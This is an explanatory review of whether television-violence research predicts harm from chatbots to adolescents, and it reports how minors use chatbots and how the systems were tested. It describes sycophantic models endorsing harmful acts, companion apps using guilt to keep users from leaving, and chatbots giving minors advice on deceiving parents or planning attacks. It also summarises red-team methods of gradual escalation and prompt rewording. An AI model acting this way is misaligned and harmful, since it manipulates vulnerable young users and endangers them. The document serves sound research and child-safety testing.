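The television estimate of 0.10 combines the effects of several processes, some of which could also work in a conversation, and leaves out anything a chatbot does that a television can't. A chatbot forecast based on this estimate may under-predict the harm from some processes and over-predict the harm from others, so the 13-year-old's gang story has to be checked against each process.

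### Imitation

Bandura divided learning by observation into four steps. A child has to notice an act, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have some reason to do so. The best evidence for this kind of learning is still his doll experiments, in which young children copied unusual blows that children who had not seen them hardly ever produced.

Written stories are a poor way to learn physical moves. The chatbot may write that the enforcer puts a rival in a headlock, but the adolescent doesn't see it done, and a 13-year-old already knows how to shove someone. Estimates based on television research should therefore overstate this part of the effect. Text is better suited to teaching verbal aggression. An adolescent who has read forty well-written threats can send any of them to a classmate. The Quebec researchers counted insults and online bullying as aggression, along with fights.

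Television and chatbots may also differ in how much reason they give minors to copy violence. In Bandura's research, children who saw a filmed attacker punished imitated him less, and television crime dramas often end with an arrest. In role-play, the adolescent can steer the story away from such an ending, so violence may go unpunished more often than it does on television. Confirming this would require counting the endings in real transcripts.

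### Learned scripts and hostile expectations

The General Aggression Model, which Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman set out in 2002, is the usual explanation of how violent media could have lasting effects. A violent scene first changes a person's thoughts, feelings and physical arousal. These affect how the person interprets what happens next, and therefore how they respond. After many repetitions, the interpretation and the response become habits. Psychologists call a stored sequence like this a script, for example "he bumped into me, he meant it, so I hit him".

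The correlation of 0.20 between violent media and hostile appraisals supports the middle of this chain. Huesmann's 15-year follow-up is consistent with lasting scripts, but his team measured viewing and aggression, not the scripts themselves.

The forecast from television research seems about right for a purely fictional gang story. Players of violent games also rehearse attacks, yet the long-term effects of games turned out to be no larger than those of television. The forecast is less reliable when the story includes real people. According to the model, people retrieve a script when their situation resembles the one in which they learned it. A story set in the adolescent's own school, with a rival named after a real classmate, resembles daily life far more closely than a western does.

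Role-play may also affect how users see themselves. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Some users wrote that their personalities were becoming more like those of the characters they played, in one case more than the user was comfortable with. Others had trouble remembering whether something had happened in a chat or in ordinary life. A few posts can't show how common these effects are, but they would matter for a user who plays a gang enforcer over a long period.

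### Arousal

Excitement takes time to subside, and the psychologist Dolf Zillmann proposed that people can mistake what remains of it for anger at whoever provokes them next. In his 1971 experiment, an accomplice provoked male students, who then watched a film and could afterward give the accomplice electric shocks. They gave stronger shocks after an erotic film than after a violent one, apparently because the erotic film had excited them more. The result supports Zillmann's theory and is evidence against attributing every short-term effect of violent films to their violence.

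A text conversation probably excites most people less than a fight on screen, because it has no soundtrack or fast cutting and the reader has to wait for each reply. Television research should therefore over-predict the harm that arousal causes in chatbot users. It would be easy to test this by comparing violent role-play with a violent film directly. Sexual role-play or a quarrel with a companion might be an exception, since either could excite an adolescent more than most television does. But arousal fades quickly, so while it may affect whether the adolescent snaps at a sibling after the session, it has little bearing on a forecast for the coming year.

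### Desensitisation

Repeated exposure to violence can weaken a person's emotional response to it. Someone who no longer finds other people's pain upsetting may be slower to help them and more willing to hurt them. In 1974, Ronald Drabman and Margaret Thomas tested whether watching violence made children slower to help. They studied 44 children aged about eight to ten, and showed some of them a violent western. They then asked each child to watch two younger children on a monitor and fetch an adult if there was trouble. The monitor played a videotape in which the younger children quarreled and then fought. The children who had seen the western took longer to get help.

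The comparison group saw no film, so the western may have slowed the other group merely by leaving them excited or distracted. The experiment also tested a single film rather than years of viewing. In the trial by Kühn's team, adults who played Grand Theft Auto for eight weeks showed no reliable fall in empathy.

Written violence doesn't show an injured face, which again suggests that television research would over-predict the harm from chatbots. But victims in a role-play can answer the adolescent, who might keep feeling sympathy if a victim pleads, or feel less if the victim turns up unhurt in the next scene. Television research could therefore over-predict or under-predict the harm, and over-prediction is only the better guess.

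### A frightening picture of the world

George Gerbner's cultivation theory concerns fear more than aggression. Programmes of many kinds show far more violence than most people ever experience. According to the theory, heavy viewers come to believe the world is that violent, overestimate their own danger and trust other people less. When Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of research in 1997, the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs was about 0.09. Confounding may explain some of that correlation. In Toronto in 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that heavy viewers were more afraid largely because they lived in neighbourhoods with more crime.

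The theory depends on large audiences seeing much the same thing, but each chatbot user gets a different story. Chatbots therefore probably affect fear less than television does on average, though they could affect an already frightened adolescent more. For example, a 13-year-old can ask a chatbot whether the boys at the bus stop are planning something, and the reply may calm the fear or confirm it.

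*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey of 1,003 young adults. Those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively and were more likely to have conversations with it that involved paranoid ideas. Paranoid people may simply start such conversations more often, but an average over all users could still conceal harm to this group.

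### Displacement

Displacement is the harm done when screen time replaces sleep, homework or time with friends, whatever is on the screen. The best television evidence for it is the school trial in San Jose, though the trial could not separate the effects of lost time from those of violent content.

An hour with a chatbot takes as much time as an hour of television, so replacing one with the other changes little in that respect. But a companion chatbot can also replace friends as someone to talk to. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) argues that adolescents could lose some of their social education as a result. It reasons that they learn from disagreement, embarrassment and rejection because other people react in ways they didn't expect, and that an agreeable chatbot rarely surprises them in this way. The argument draws on developmental research and consultations with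 experts, not on measurements of chatbot users over time. It is plausible enough to expect that television research would under-predict social withdrawal, though finding out what Character.AI users actually give up requires looking at the studies that measured it.

### Replying to what the adolescent intends

A television programme continues in the same way whatever the viewer says, but a chatbot responds to the user. If a 13-year-old types "tomorrow I'm going to make him sorry", the chatbot's reply may approve of the plan, question it or help with it.

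Friends do something similar, which psychologists call deviancy training. Adolescents reinforce one another's antisocial attitudes and behaviour by responding warmly to them, for instance with laughter, according to *Friendly fire*, a study of violent games and friendship. The review *When Being Bad Feels Good* explains that the theory combines imitation with direct reinforcement. Television could show viewers behaviour to imitate but couldn't directly reinforce their own.

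Researchers have filmed adolescents talking with their friends to test this. In the studies summarised in *Observed Normativity and Deviance in Friendship Dyads’ Conversations About Sex*, more rule-breaking talk, and more approval of it, was associated with developing aggression, violence and substance use. In one of these studies, 206 young men spent five minutes discussing the girls they knew, and the researchers related any hostile talk to aggression towards the men's partners. A survey in *An investigation of the relation between online and offline violence* suggests that friends' conduct matters more than the content they expose each other to. Having deviant friends strongly predicted violence, while exposure to violent social media through friends did not. But aggressive adolescents tend to choose each other as friends, so these associations overstate the friends' influence.

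A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its user, could act like an approving friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 language models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a position.

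The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

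| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These percentages are differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale, so the 10% does not mean that one person in ten decided against apologising. In the live chat, willingness fell by 0.49 points. If the two groups were of equal size, the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so *d* is about 0.26. That is almost the same as the 0.27 found for violent films and children's observed aggression, although reluctance to apologise is a much milder outcome than hitting someone. In letters that participants wrote to the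 other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The result may therefore mean that approval made people more stubborn, that disapproval made them more conciliatory, or both. A forecaster who treats it only as evidence of harm ignores the possibility that a frank chatbot did some good.

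Using a colder style or telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect on their judgement. If adolescents react as these adults did, a label saying "this is an AI" will do very little to protect the 13-year-old. Participants also said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving adviser, which gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable.

Experiments on whether adolescents follow a virtual agent have mostly measured risk-taking. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, asked 113 adolescents aged about 17 to inflate virtual balloons for points, knowing that any balloon could burst. An avatar that urged caution reduced the average number of pumps from 1,158 to 1,042. An avatar that encouraged them to keep pumping made no difference (1,204 alone and 1,202 with the avatar). Nagata and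 colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that encouraging avatars lead adolescents to take more risks, but risk-taking was higher with the encouraging avatar only in comparison with the discouraging one.

Younger adolescents may be easier to lead into risk. In an experiment reanalysed in *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making*, 157 people aged 10 to 26 made riskier choices after seeing a reckless virtual agent's choices, and the youngest changed most. Caution may also be harder to teach than the balloon game suggests. *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (Haddad, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) found that 40 adolescents tended to resist safe advice about the riskiest gambles, though they followed risky advice less than adults did. A gambling game is very different from a fight at school, but these results suggest that a chatbot's replies could move the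 13-year-old's intentions in either direction, which makes the content of the replies more important than the number of violent scenes.

### Making it hard to leave

Broadcasters have always tried to hold their audience, but a cliffhanger is the same for all viewers, whether or not they are about to stop watching. A companion chatbot can respond to a user's goodbye by trying to keep the conversation going.

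*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified those that used emotional pressure to prolong the chat. These made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

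The published average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", although no human user took part in this test. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies described physically holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular role-play characters, and a possessive character may cling to the user because its creator wrote it that way. The companies profit from longer sessions, but the test can't show that they designed these replies.

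De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 11.5% to 23.2% of the human conversations in three other datasets. If 37% of those farewells drew a manipulative reply, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would include one. People said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, so the figure for those would be nearly one in five. An adolescent who role-plays for an hour a day could therefore get such a reply every week.

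To test the effect of manipulative replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults, aged 42 on average, chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion instead wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement fits the messages better than the time, which rose about sixfold. Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra engagement, while enjoyment did not. About three quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving.

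An extra 82 seconds would lengthen the 13-year-old's daily hour by about 2% and barely change the forecast for aggression. The greater worry is the effect of months of such goodbyes. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a chatbot's simulated distress appeals to the user's urge to look after others. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. If so, the tactics should work better on users who are already attached, but this still needs testing. In one post from the Reddit analysis that fits De Freitas's argument, a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

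### Being treated as a friend

Television viewers also grow fond of characters and presenters, but the relationship is one-sided. De Freitas compares AI companions with other things people become attached to on seven features, including responding to the person, always being available and seeming to need care. De Freitas assigned these features by judgement rather than measurement, giving celebrities one, an apparent inner life, and AI companions all seven at least in part.

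Many minors compare chatbots to friends. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey of people aged 9 to 17 in which 35% said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Children held similar beliefs before today's chatbots existed. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which 65% of children aged 6 to 10 thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret.

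The way a chatbot talks affects how close adolescents feel to it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents two short transcripts in which a student complains that a project group ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot says it cares and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the transparent version, it mentions that AI has no feelings, and it talks about students in general. In both versions, the chatbot encourages the student to raise the problem with the group.

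Among the 253 adolescents, aged 11 to 15, who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Another 27 adolescents didn't want to chat with either. Parents choosing for their child also favored the relational chatbot, but by a smaller margin, 53.4% to 28.8%. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated emotional closeness at 3.62 for the relational chatbot and 2.83 for the transparent one.

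Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. But the average ratings were 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the other, a larger difference than the statistically significant one for trust (3.95 and 3.64). Some adolescents may have preferred the relational chatbot partly because it seemed more useful.

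The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation, and were more anxious, by nearly two thirds of a standard deviation. Depressive symptoms didn't differ significantly. Kim and colleagues describe the first group as vulnerable, but its average anxiety score was 51.3 on a scale where 50 is normal. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot was unusually calm, with an average of 44.9. These results show that a warm style appeals to ordinary adolescents, and somewhat more to anxious ones. Because the adolescents only read transcripts, the study can't show how the style affects them.

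Posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues describe longer use. Users described chatbots as always available and unable to judge them, and some wrote that real people now struggled to meet their expectations. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on finding the site down. Of the 3,930 posts, 1,730 mentioned guilt, stigma, academic trouble or loss of control. This proportion cannot show how common these problems are among users, because the researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. They also inferred the writers' ages from the text and could not verify them.

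The television estimate covers only aggression, so it gives little basis for forecasting dependence or withdrawal.

### Advice about a real situation

A television drama can show a boy hiding alcohol from his parents, but a chatbot can tell a particular child how to do it. Radesky and colleagues cite reports of chatbots telling young users how to lie to their parents, hide the smell of alcohol or stop taking medication. They argue that children are more likely to follow such advice when they trust a chatbot too much, especially if they have become attached to it. Their article is an opinion piece, and the reports it cites don't show how many children followed the advice.

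Self-harm is the most serious example. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The question was about what the chatbot had written, so the figure does not measure what the adolescents did next.

A forecast of harm from chatbots' bad advice based on television research is likely to be most inaccurate for a small number of users. The television forecast is a slight average rise in aggression across many children. Harm from bad advice depends on what one adolescent asks and how the chatbot answers, so it could be severe for a few and absent for nearly everyone else.

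### Reasons the forecast could be too high

Adolescents write much of the violence in their role-plays with chatbots, perhaps half of the violent sentences, whereas children watching television see violence that other people wrote. If only the chatbot's half counts as exposure, the predicted rise in the 13-year-old's aggression falls from 0.2 standard deviations to 0.1, which would move an average adolescent to the 54th percentile instead of the 58th. Halving the estimate may reduce it too much, since writing an attack could be a form of rehearsal, but the evidence from games gives little reason to think that rehearsal adds much.

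Surveys will be hard to interpret because users write much of the violent role-play themselves, so a transcript is partly a record of what they already had in mind. In the earlier example, hostility alone produced a correlation of 0.15 between violent viewing and later aggression. If this makes hostility twice as closely related to violent role-play as to violent viewing (0.60 instead of 0.30), role-play will correlate with later aggression at 0.30 even if it has no effect. A researcher comparing the two correlations could easily make the mistake of concluding that chatbots are twice as harmful as television.

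Chatbots can also refuse a violent request or redirect the story, which no film can do for a particular viewer. The adolescents in the balloon game responded to caution but not to encouragement. Flourish let every simulated user leave without pressure, so clinging results from how companies and users design a chatbot and can be avoided. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose chatbot disagreed with them were more willing to make peace. A chatbot could disagree in the same way with an adolescent planning revenge, if its developer has designed it to.

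Some users gain comfort, which a forecast of aggression does not measure. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The chatbot thus relieves loneliness better than a video but may do so less well than another person, so its value depends on what the adolescent would otherwise be doing.

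Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected also describe practical benefits. One user practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to speak to a crush. Another tried out different pronouns before using them with anyone else. Some used fictional scenes to approach painful experiences that they could not yet describe directly. A violent story may occasionally serve that purpose, so the psychologist should ask what the gang story means to the 13-year-old before counting every scene as harmful exposure.

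The clearest television findings concern younger children, such as Bandura's four-year-olds and the hockey players aged seven to nine. Results for adolescents are more mixed. An estimate of harm based partly on studies of young children may be too high for a 13-year-old, who has firmer habits and understands fiction better.

Predictions from television research are more likely to be too high than too low for this adolescent while the gang story stays fictional. Underestimating the harm becomes more likely once real classmates appear in the story or the adolescent relies on the chatbot for company and advice. Confidence is moderate at best for every pathway, because few researchers have had minors talk to a chatbot and then measured their behavior.

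| Pathway | Television evidence | Chatbot counterpart | Likely direction of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Strong for unusual acts copied by young children | Written attacks, threats and insults | Over-predicts physical acts; may under-predict verbal ones | Moderate for physical acts, low for verbal |
| Scripts and hostile expectations | Correlation of 0.20 with hostile appraisals | Rehearsal in a story, sometimes with real people in it | About right for fiction; under-predicts when real people appear | Low to moderate |
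| Arousal | Good for minutes after a film | Text, usually slower and silent | Over-predicts | Moderate |
| Desensitisation | Slower helping after one violent film | Victims the user can't see but who can answer | Probably over-predicts | Low |
| Frightening picture of the world | Average correlation of about 0.09, partly confounded | Stories and answers that differ for each user | Over-predicts on average; may under-predict for fearful users | Low |
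| Displacement | One school trial, which also reduced violent content | Lost time, and a substitute for friends | Under-predicts withdrawal | Low to moderate |
| Reply to a stated intention | None | Approval, disagreement or help | Under-predicts if the chatbot approves; over-predicts if it disagrees | Moderate for adults, low for minors |
| Resistance to leaving | Cliffhangers, the same for every viewer | Guilt, curiosity or restraint at the goodbye | Slightly under-predicts exposure; effect on dependence unknown | Moderate for exposure, low for dependence |
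| Friendship | One-sided fondness for characters | A companion that responds and seems to care | Under-predicts dependence; ignores comfort | Low to moderate |
| Specific advice | None | Instructions fitted to the user's situation | Under-predicts rare, severe harm | Moderate for direction, low for size |

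## Measuring what minors meet in chatbot conversations

The forecast for the 13-year-old assumes that an hour a day of violent role-play is two standard deviations above the average exposure. Television researchers could check an assumption like this by counting the violence in a programme and asking who had watched it. Chatbot researchers have only logs of what minors type, surveys of what minors remember, and tests by adults posing as minors.

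### Counting violence on television

The most thorough count was the National Television Violence Study, which researchers at four American universities carried out over three seasons in the mid-1990s with money from the cable television industry. Each year they picked about 2,700 programmes at random from 23 channels to represent a typical week of each channel's output. They left out sport, game shows and breaking news, among other things.

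To count as violence, an act had to involve physical force, or a credible threat of it, meant to hurt a living being. Injuries counted too if the attack itself happened off screen. Coders recorded a new violent interaction whenever the attacker, the target or the type of act changed. Five punches thrown at the same guard were one interaction, while a threat to the guard followed by a shooting made two. The coders also noted the weapon, the victim's pain and whether anyone punished the attacker. (In the first year, the attacker went unpunished in about 73% of violent scenes.)

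Later work with the study's data put the rate at about 14 violent incidents an hour in children's programmes and 6 in other programmes. With rates like these, a child's exposure is a simple sum:

$$E = \sum_p h_p v_p$$

where *h* is the number of hours the child watches programme *p* and *v* is the number of violent incidents per hour in it. A child who watches two hours of children's programmes and one hour of other programmes a day sees about 2 × 14 + 1 × 6 = 34 incidents.

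Most of the long-term studies, including the one in Quebec, measured exposure much more crudely than this.

### Why conversations have no such rating

Unlike television, a chatbot has no schedule to sample, and the rate *v* is specific to one user on one day. Researchers could calculate a rate for a popular gang-boss character by averaging over everyone who talks to it, but the average might describe none of them. If one user in ten has a story with 50 violent acts an hour and the other nine have none, the average is five an hour.

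Counting violent incidents in text also requires new rules. One sentence can contain a threat, a punch and a shooting, and the number of incidents per hour depends on how fast the adolescent types. Coders would have to decide whether violence the adolescent wrote counts as exposure. They could settle these questions with enough transcripts showing both sides of the conversation, but the companies hold the transcripts and outside researchers seldom see them.

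### What minors type

The largest set of logs comes from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), which analysed what 3,363 Americans under 18 typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Parents had installed a monitoring app made by the company Aura, and an optional keyboard in it recorded the text. The researchers divided the text into 42,355 user-app-days, each containing everything one user typed into one app on one day. A language model labelled each user-app-day with any of 11 themes. When the researchers checked the model against 360 records that people had coded, its average accuracy score across the themes was 0.81 out of 1. That is good, but the average doesn't show how often the model mislabelled violence.

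Violence appeared on 15% of user-app-days, second only to using the chatbot as a tool (62%). Role-play counted as violent if it included killing, shooting, punching, hitting or slapping. One instance was enough to count the whole day as violent, so the 15% figure doesn't reflect how long the violence lasted or how severe it was.

These figures allow a rough check on the assumption about the 13-year-old's exposure. The study recorded 6,460 violent user-app-days. An adolescent who had violent conversations on at least half of the study's 273 days would account for at least 137 of these, so at most 47 users, or 1.4%, could have done so. On a bell curve, two standard deviations above average is the top 2.3%. The assumption is therefore reasonable as a ranking, although the keyboard missed some use and the logs don't record hours.

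Users typed more words on violent days than on days with any other theme. Maheux and colleagues suggest that violent exchanges may involve or elicit more engagement. But part of the pattern must come from the labelling rule, and would appear even if violence had no effect on engagement. A day counts as violent if it includes one violent phrase, and longer conversations have more chances to include one. If every message had a 1% chance of containing such a phrase, whatever the topic, a day with 6 messages, the median in this study, would have a 6% chance of counting as violent, and a day with 100 messages would have a 63% chance.

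The age pattern is more solid. Violence appeared on 15% to 24% of user-app-days in the age groups under 12, but on only 6% to 8% at ages 16 and 17. Older adolescents use chatbots more for homework, which lowers their percentage even if they write just as much violence. Counting violent app-days per user avoids this problem. The count is about 1.5 to 2.4 for under-12s and 0.9 to 1.2 at ages 16 and 17, so the difference is smaller but remains. If users of unknown age were typical, the published totals also imply violence on roughly 16% to 18% of user-app-days at ages 12 to 15. By that percentage, 13-year-olds seem closer to younger children than to older adolescents.

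Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low for minors in general, because these families had paid for supervision and a child could switch the keyboard off before a risky conversation. The figures could also be too high, because some parents buy a monitoring app when they are already worried about their child. The researchers acknowledge that this may be especially common with younger children. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, which sells more subscriptions if parents are alarmed. That is a reason to check their calculations, though most are simple counts.

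A bigger limitation is that the keyboard recorded only what minors typed, so the logs measure only part of what they were exposed to. If a 13-year-old typed "I blocked his punch", the chatbot may have started the fight or been trying to end it.

### One dataset and several percentages

Seven months before the journal paper, Aura (2025) published a report that appears to use the same data, since it also covers more than 3,000 children and 42,000 days of activity. The report found violence in about 37% of companionship interactions, which made up 42% of use. Violent companionship interactions were therefore about 15.5% of all use (0.42 × 0.37), almost exactly the 15% that Maheux and colleagues found for violence across all use. The two figures agree if nearly all the violence occurred in companionship interactions.

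| Violence as a share of | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All user-app-days | 15% | Maheux and colleagues |
| User-app-days at ages 16 and 17 | 6–8% | Maheux and colleagues |
| Users with at least one violent day | 21% | Maheux and colleagues |
| Companionship interactions | about 37% | Aura |
| Companionship conversations at age 11 | 44% | Aura |

Journalists can easily misreport shares of conversations as shares of children. Harrison Dupré writes in *The Things Young Kids Are Using AI for Are Absolutely Horrifying* that 42% of minors turned to AI for companionship and 37% of those had violent conversations, but neither figure is a share of children. Aura (2026) made the same kind of mistake when it announced the journal paper, giving 62% as the share of "kids" who use AI as a tool. That is the share of user-app-days, and the share of users is 83%.

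The 37% figure gives the 13-year-old's parents a better idea of how often companion chats turn violent, while the 21% figure is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how many young chatbot users write about violence at all.

### What adolescents report

Researchers can use surveys to ask minors about the chatbot's side of the conversation, which keyboard data miss. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, asked a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction with chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one.

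The university's announcement describes this group as nearly half of users in one place and nearly half of "the teens surveyed" in another. These are very different claims, because only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives the figure as a share of users, which is more plausible. If 47.1% of the whole sample had encountered one of these harms, that would be 78% of everyone who had ever tried a chatbot, including those who had tried one only once or twice.

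The same question applies to the most serious items. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 14.7% of adolescents were exposed to self-harm messages and 13.0% to suicidal messages. The table shows what each figure means under the two readings.

| Experience | Published figure | If of users: share of all adolescents | If of all adolescents: share of users |
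|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 13 harms | 47.1% | 28% | 78% |
| Self-harm messages | 14.7% | 8.8% | 24% |
| Suicidal messages | 13.0% | 7.8% | 22% |

If the 14.7% is a share of users, about 307 adolescents in the sample reported self-harm messages. In their review, Nagata and colleagues give it as a share of all 3,466 adolescents, which would overstate the number by two thirds.

The harms also differ greatly in severity. The most common, reported by 32.3%, was a request for personal information that made them uncomfortable. A chatbot that asks which school someone goes to could qualify, so the 47.1% does not measure how many came to harm. For self-harm, one of the serious items, the abstract refers to exposure to messages, while the university says that chatbots "encouraged" it. A sad story in which a character talks about hurting herself would fit the abstract's description without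 encouraging anyone.

The survey's figures seem high. Among users, 49.2% said they had turned to chatbots for emotional or mental health support, or about 30% of the whole sample. Pew and Common Sense Media both found 12%. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, but joke answers could also contribute, and they distort estimates of rare experiences most. If 5% of users ticked every box as a joke, they would account for about a third of the 14.7%.

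Thirteen-year-olds reported most harms more often than older adolescents did, including encouragement towards illegal or risky behaviour. That fits the age pattern in the keystroke logs, which don't depend on memory or honesty. Boys also reported more harms than girls. Younger boys may have riskier conversations or may exaggerate more, and we can't tell which from the survey.

### What testers can get a chatbot to write

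Adults posing as minors can record both sides of a conversation and give every chatbot the same prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with CNN in late 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged it 76% of the time, so the other nine must have averaged about 5%.

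Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. The companies didn't dispute the results in their replies, but the changes they reported mean that the 75% describes systems from a year ago.

The 75% also gives each chatbot equal weight, although far more adolescents use ChatGPT than Replika, and it depends on the script the testers used. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026) describes how they moved their conversations gradually from grievance and distress towards planning. This is more realistic than a single blunt request, but very few 13-year-olds ever have such a conversation. The result is evidence that safeguards were weak when testers deliberately challenged them, but it is not an estimate of how many minors received help with violence.

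Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had a better design for measuring change. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards, more than 4,000 prompts in all. In October the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account produced no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

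OpenAI disputes the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company says much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This could explain the missing alerts on new accounts, but not the missed referrals, because the chatbot itself makes those. OpenAI also says that, in its own larger-scale data, users under 18 saw hotline information more often during the period. That may be true, but the increase doesn't show what share of cases the chatbot catches, and it could still miss a quarter of them. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), though its findings here were unfavorable to the company.

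Under OpenAI's rules, its model should not enable first-person violent role-play for users under 18, even if it isn't graphic, so ChatGPT is supposed to refuse the 13-year-old's gang story on a teen account. But in the assessment, the institute's adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13. OpenAI says it uses several signals to predict a user's age, which can take up to two weeks, and adds some protection in the meantime. An adolescent who gives a false age could still have days of violent role-play before the rule applied, if it ever did.

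A third test shows how much the rate of harmful answers depends on the tester. In November the group behind the CNN test, by then calling itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reported on four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) states that 41% of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs drew a harmful answer at first. The share rose to 82% after the researchers reworded the prompts that had not drawn one. Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute had found a month earlier that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for self-harm or eating disorders.

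Both findings could be right. The campaign group counted an answer as harmful if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal, or if it gave enabling information alongside a warning, whereas the institute was describing instructions. Each also wrote its own prompts, and no one has established which set is closer to what adolescents ask.

### Hazard, exposure and harm

A harmful answer that a tester can obtain is a hazard. Exposure begins when a minor receives such an answer, and harm when the minor is worse off because of it. For harm that starts with a risky question, the expected share of minors harmed is roughly

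$$H = q \times h \times d$$

where *q* is the share of minors who ask such a question, *h* is the chance of a harmful answer, and *d* is how much that answer raises the chance of harm. The tests estimate only *h*, and only for the testers' own prompts. Suppose that 100,000 minors use a chatbot, 1% of them ask, 41% of those get a harmful answer, and the answer raises the chance of harm by two percentage points. About eight would be harmed. If 10% ask, the number is 82, with no change in the chatbot. The value of *d* is just as uncertain, since it depends on the adolescent's state of mind and on what a search engine would have supplied anyway.

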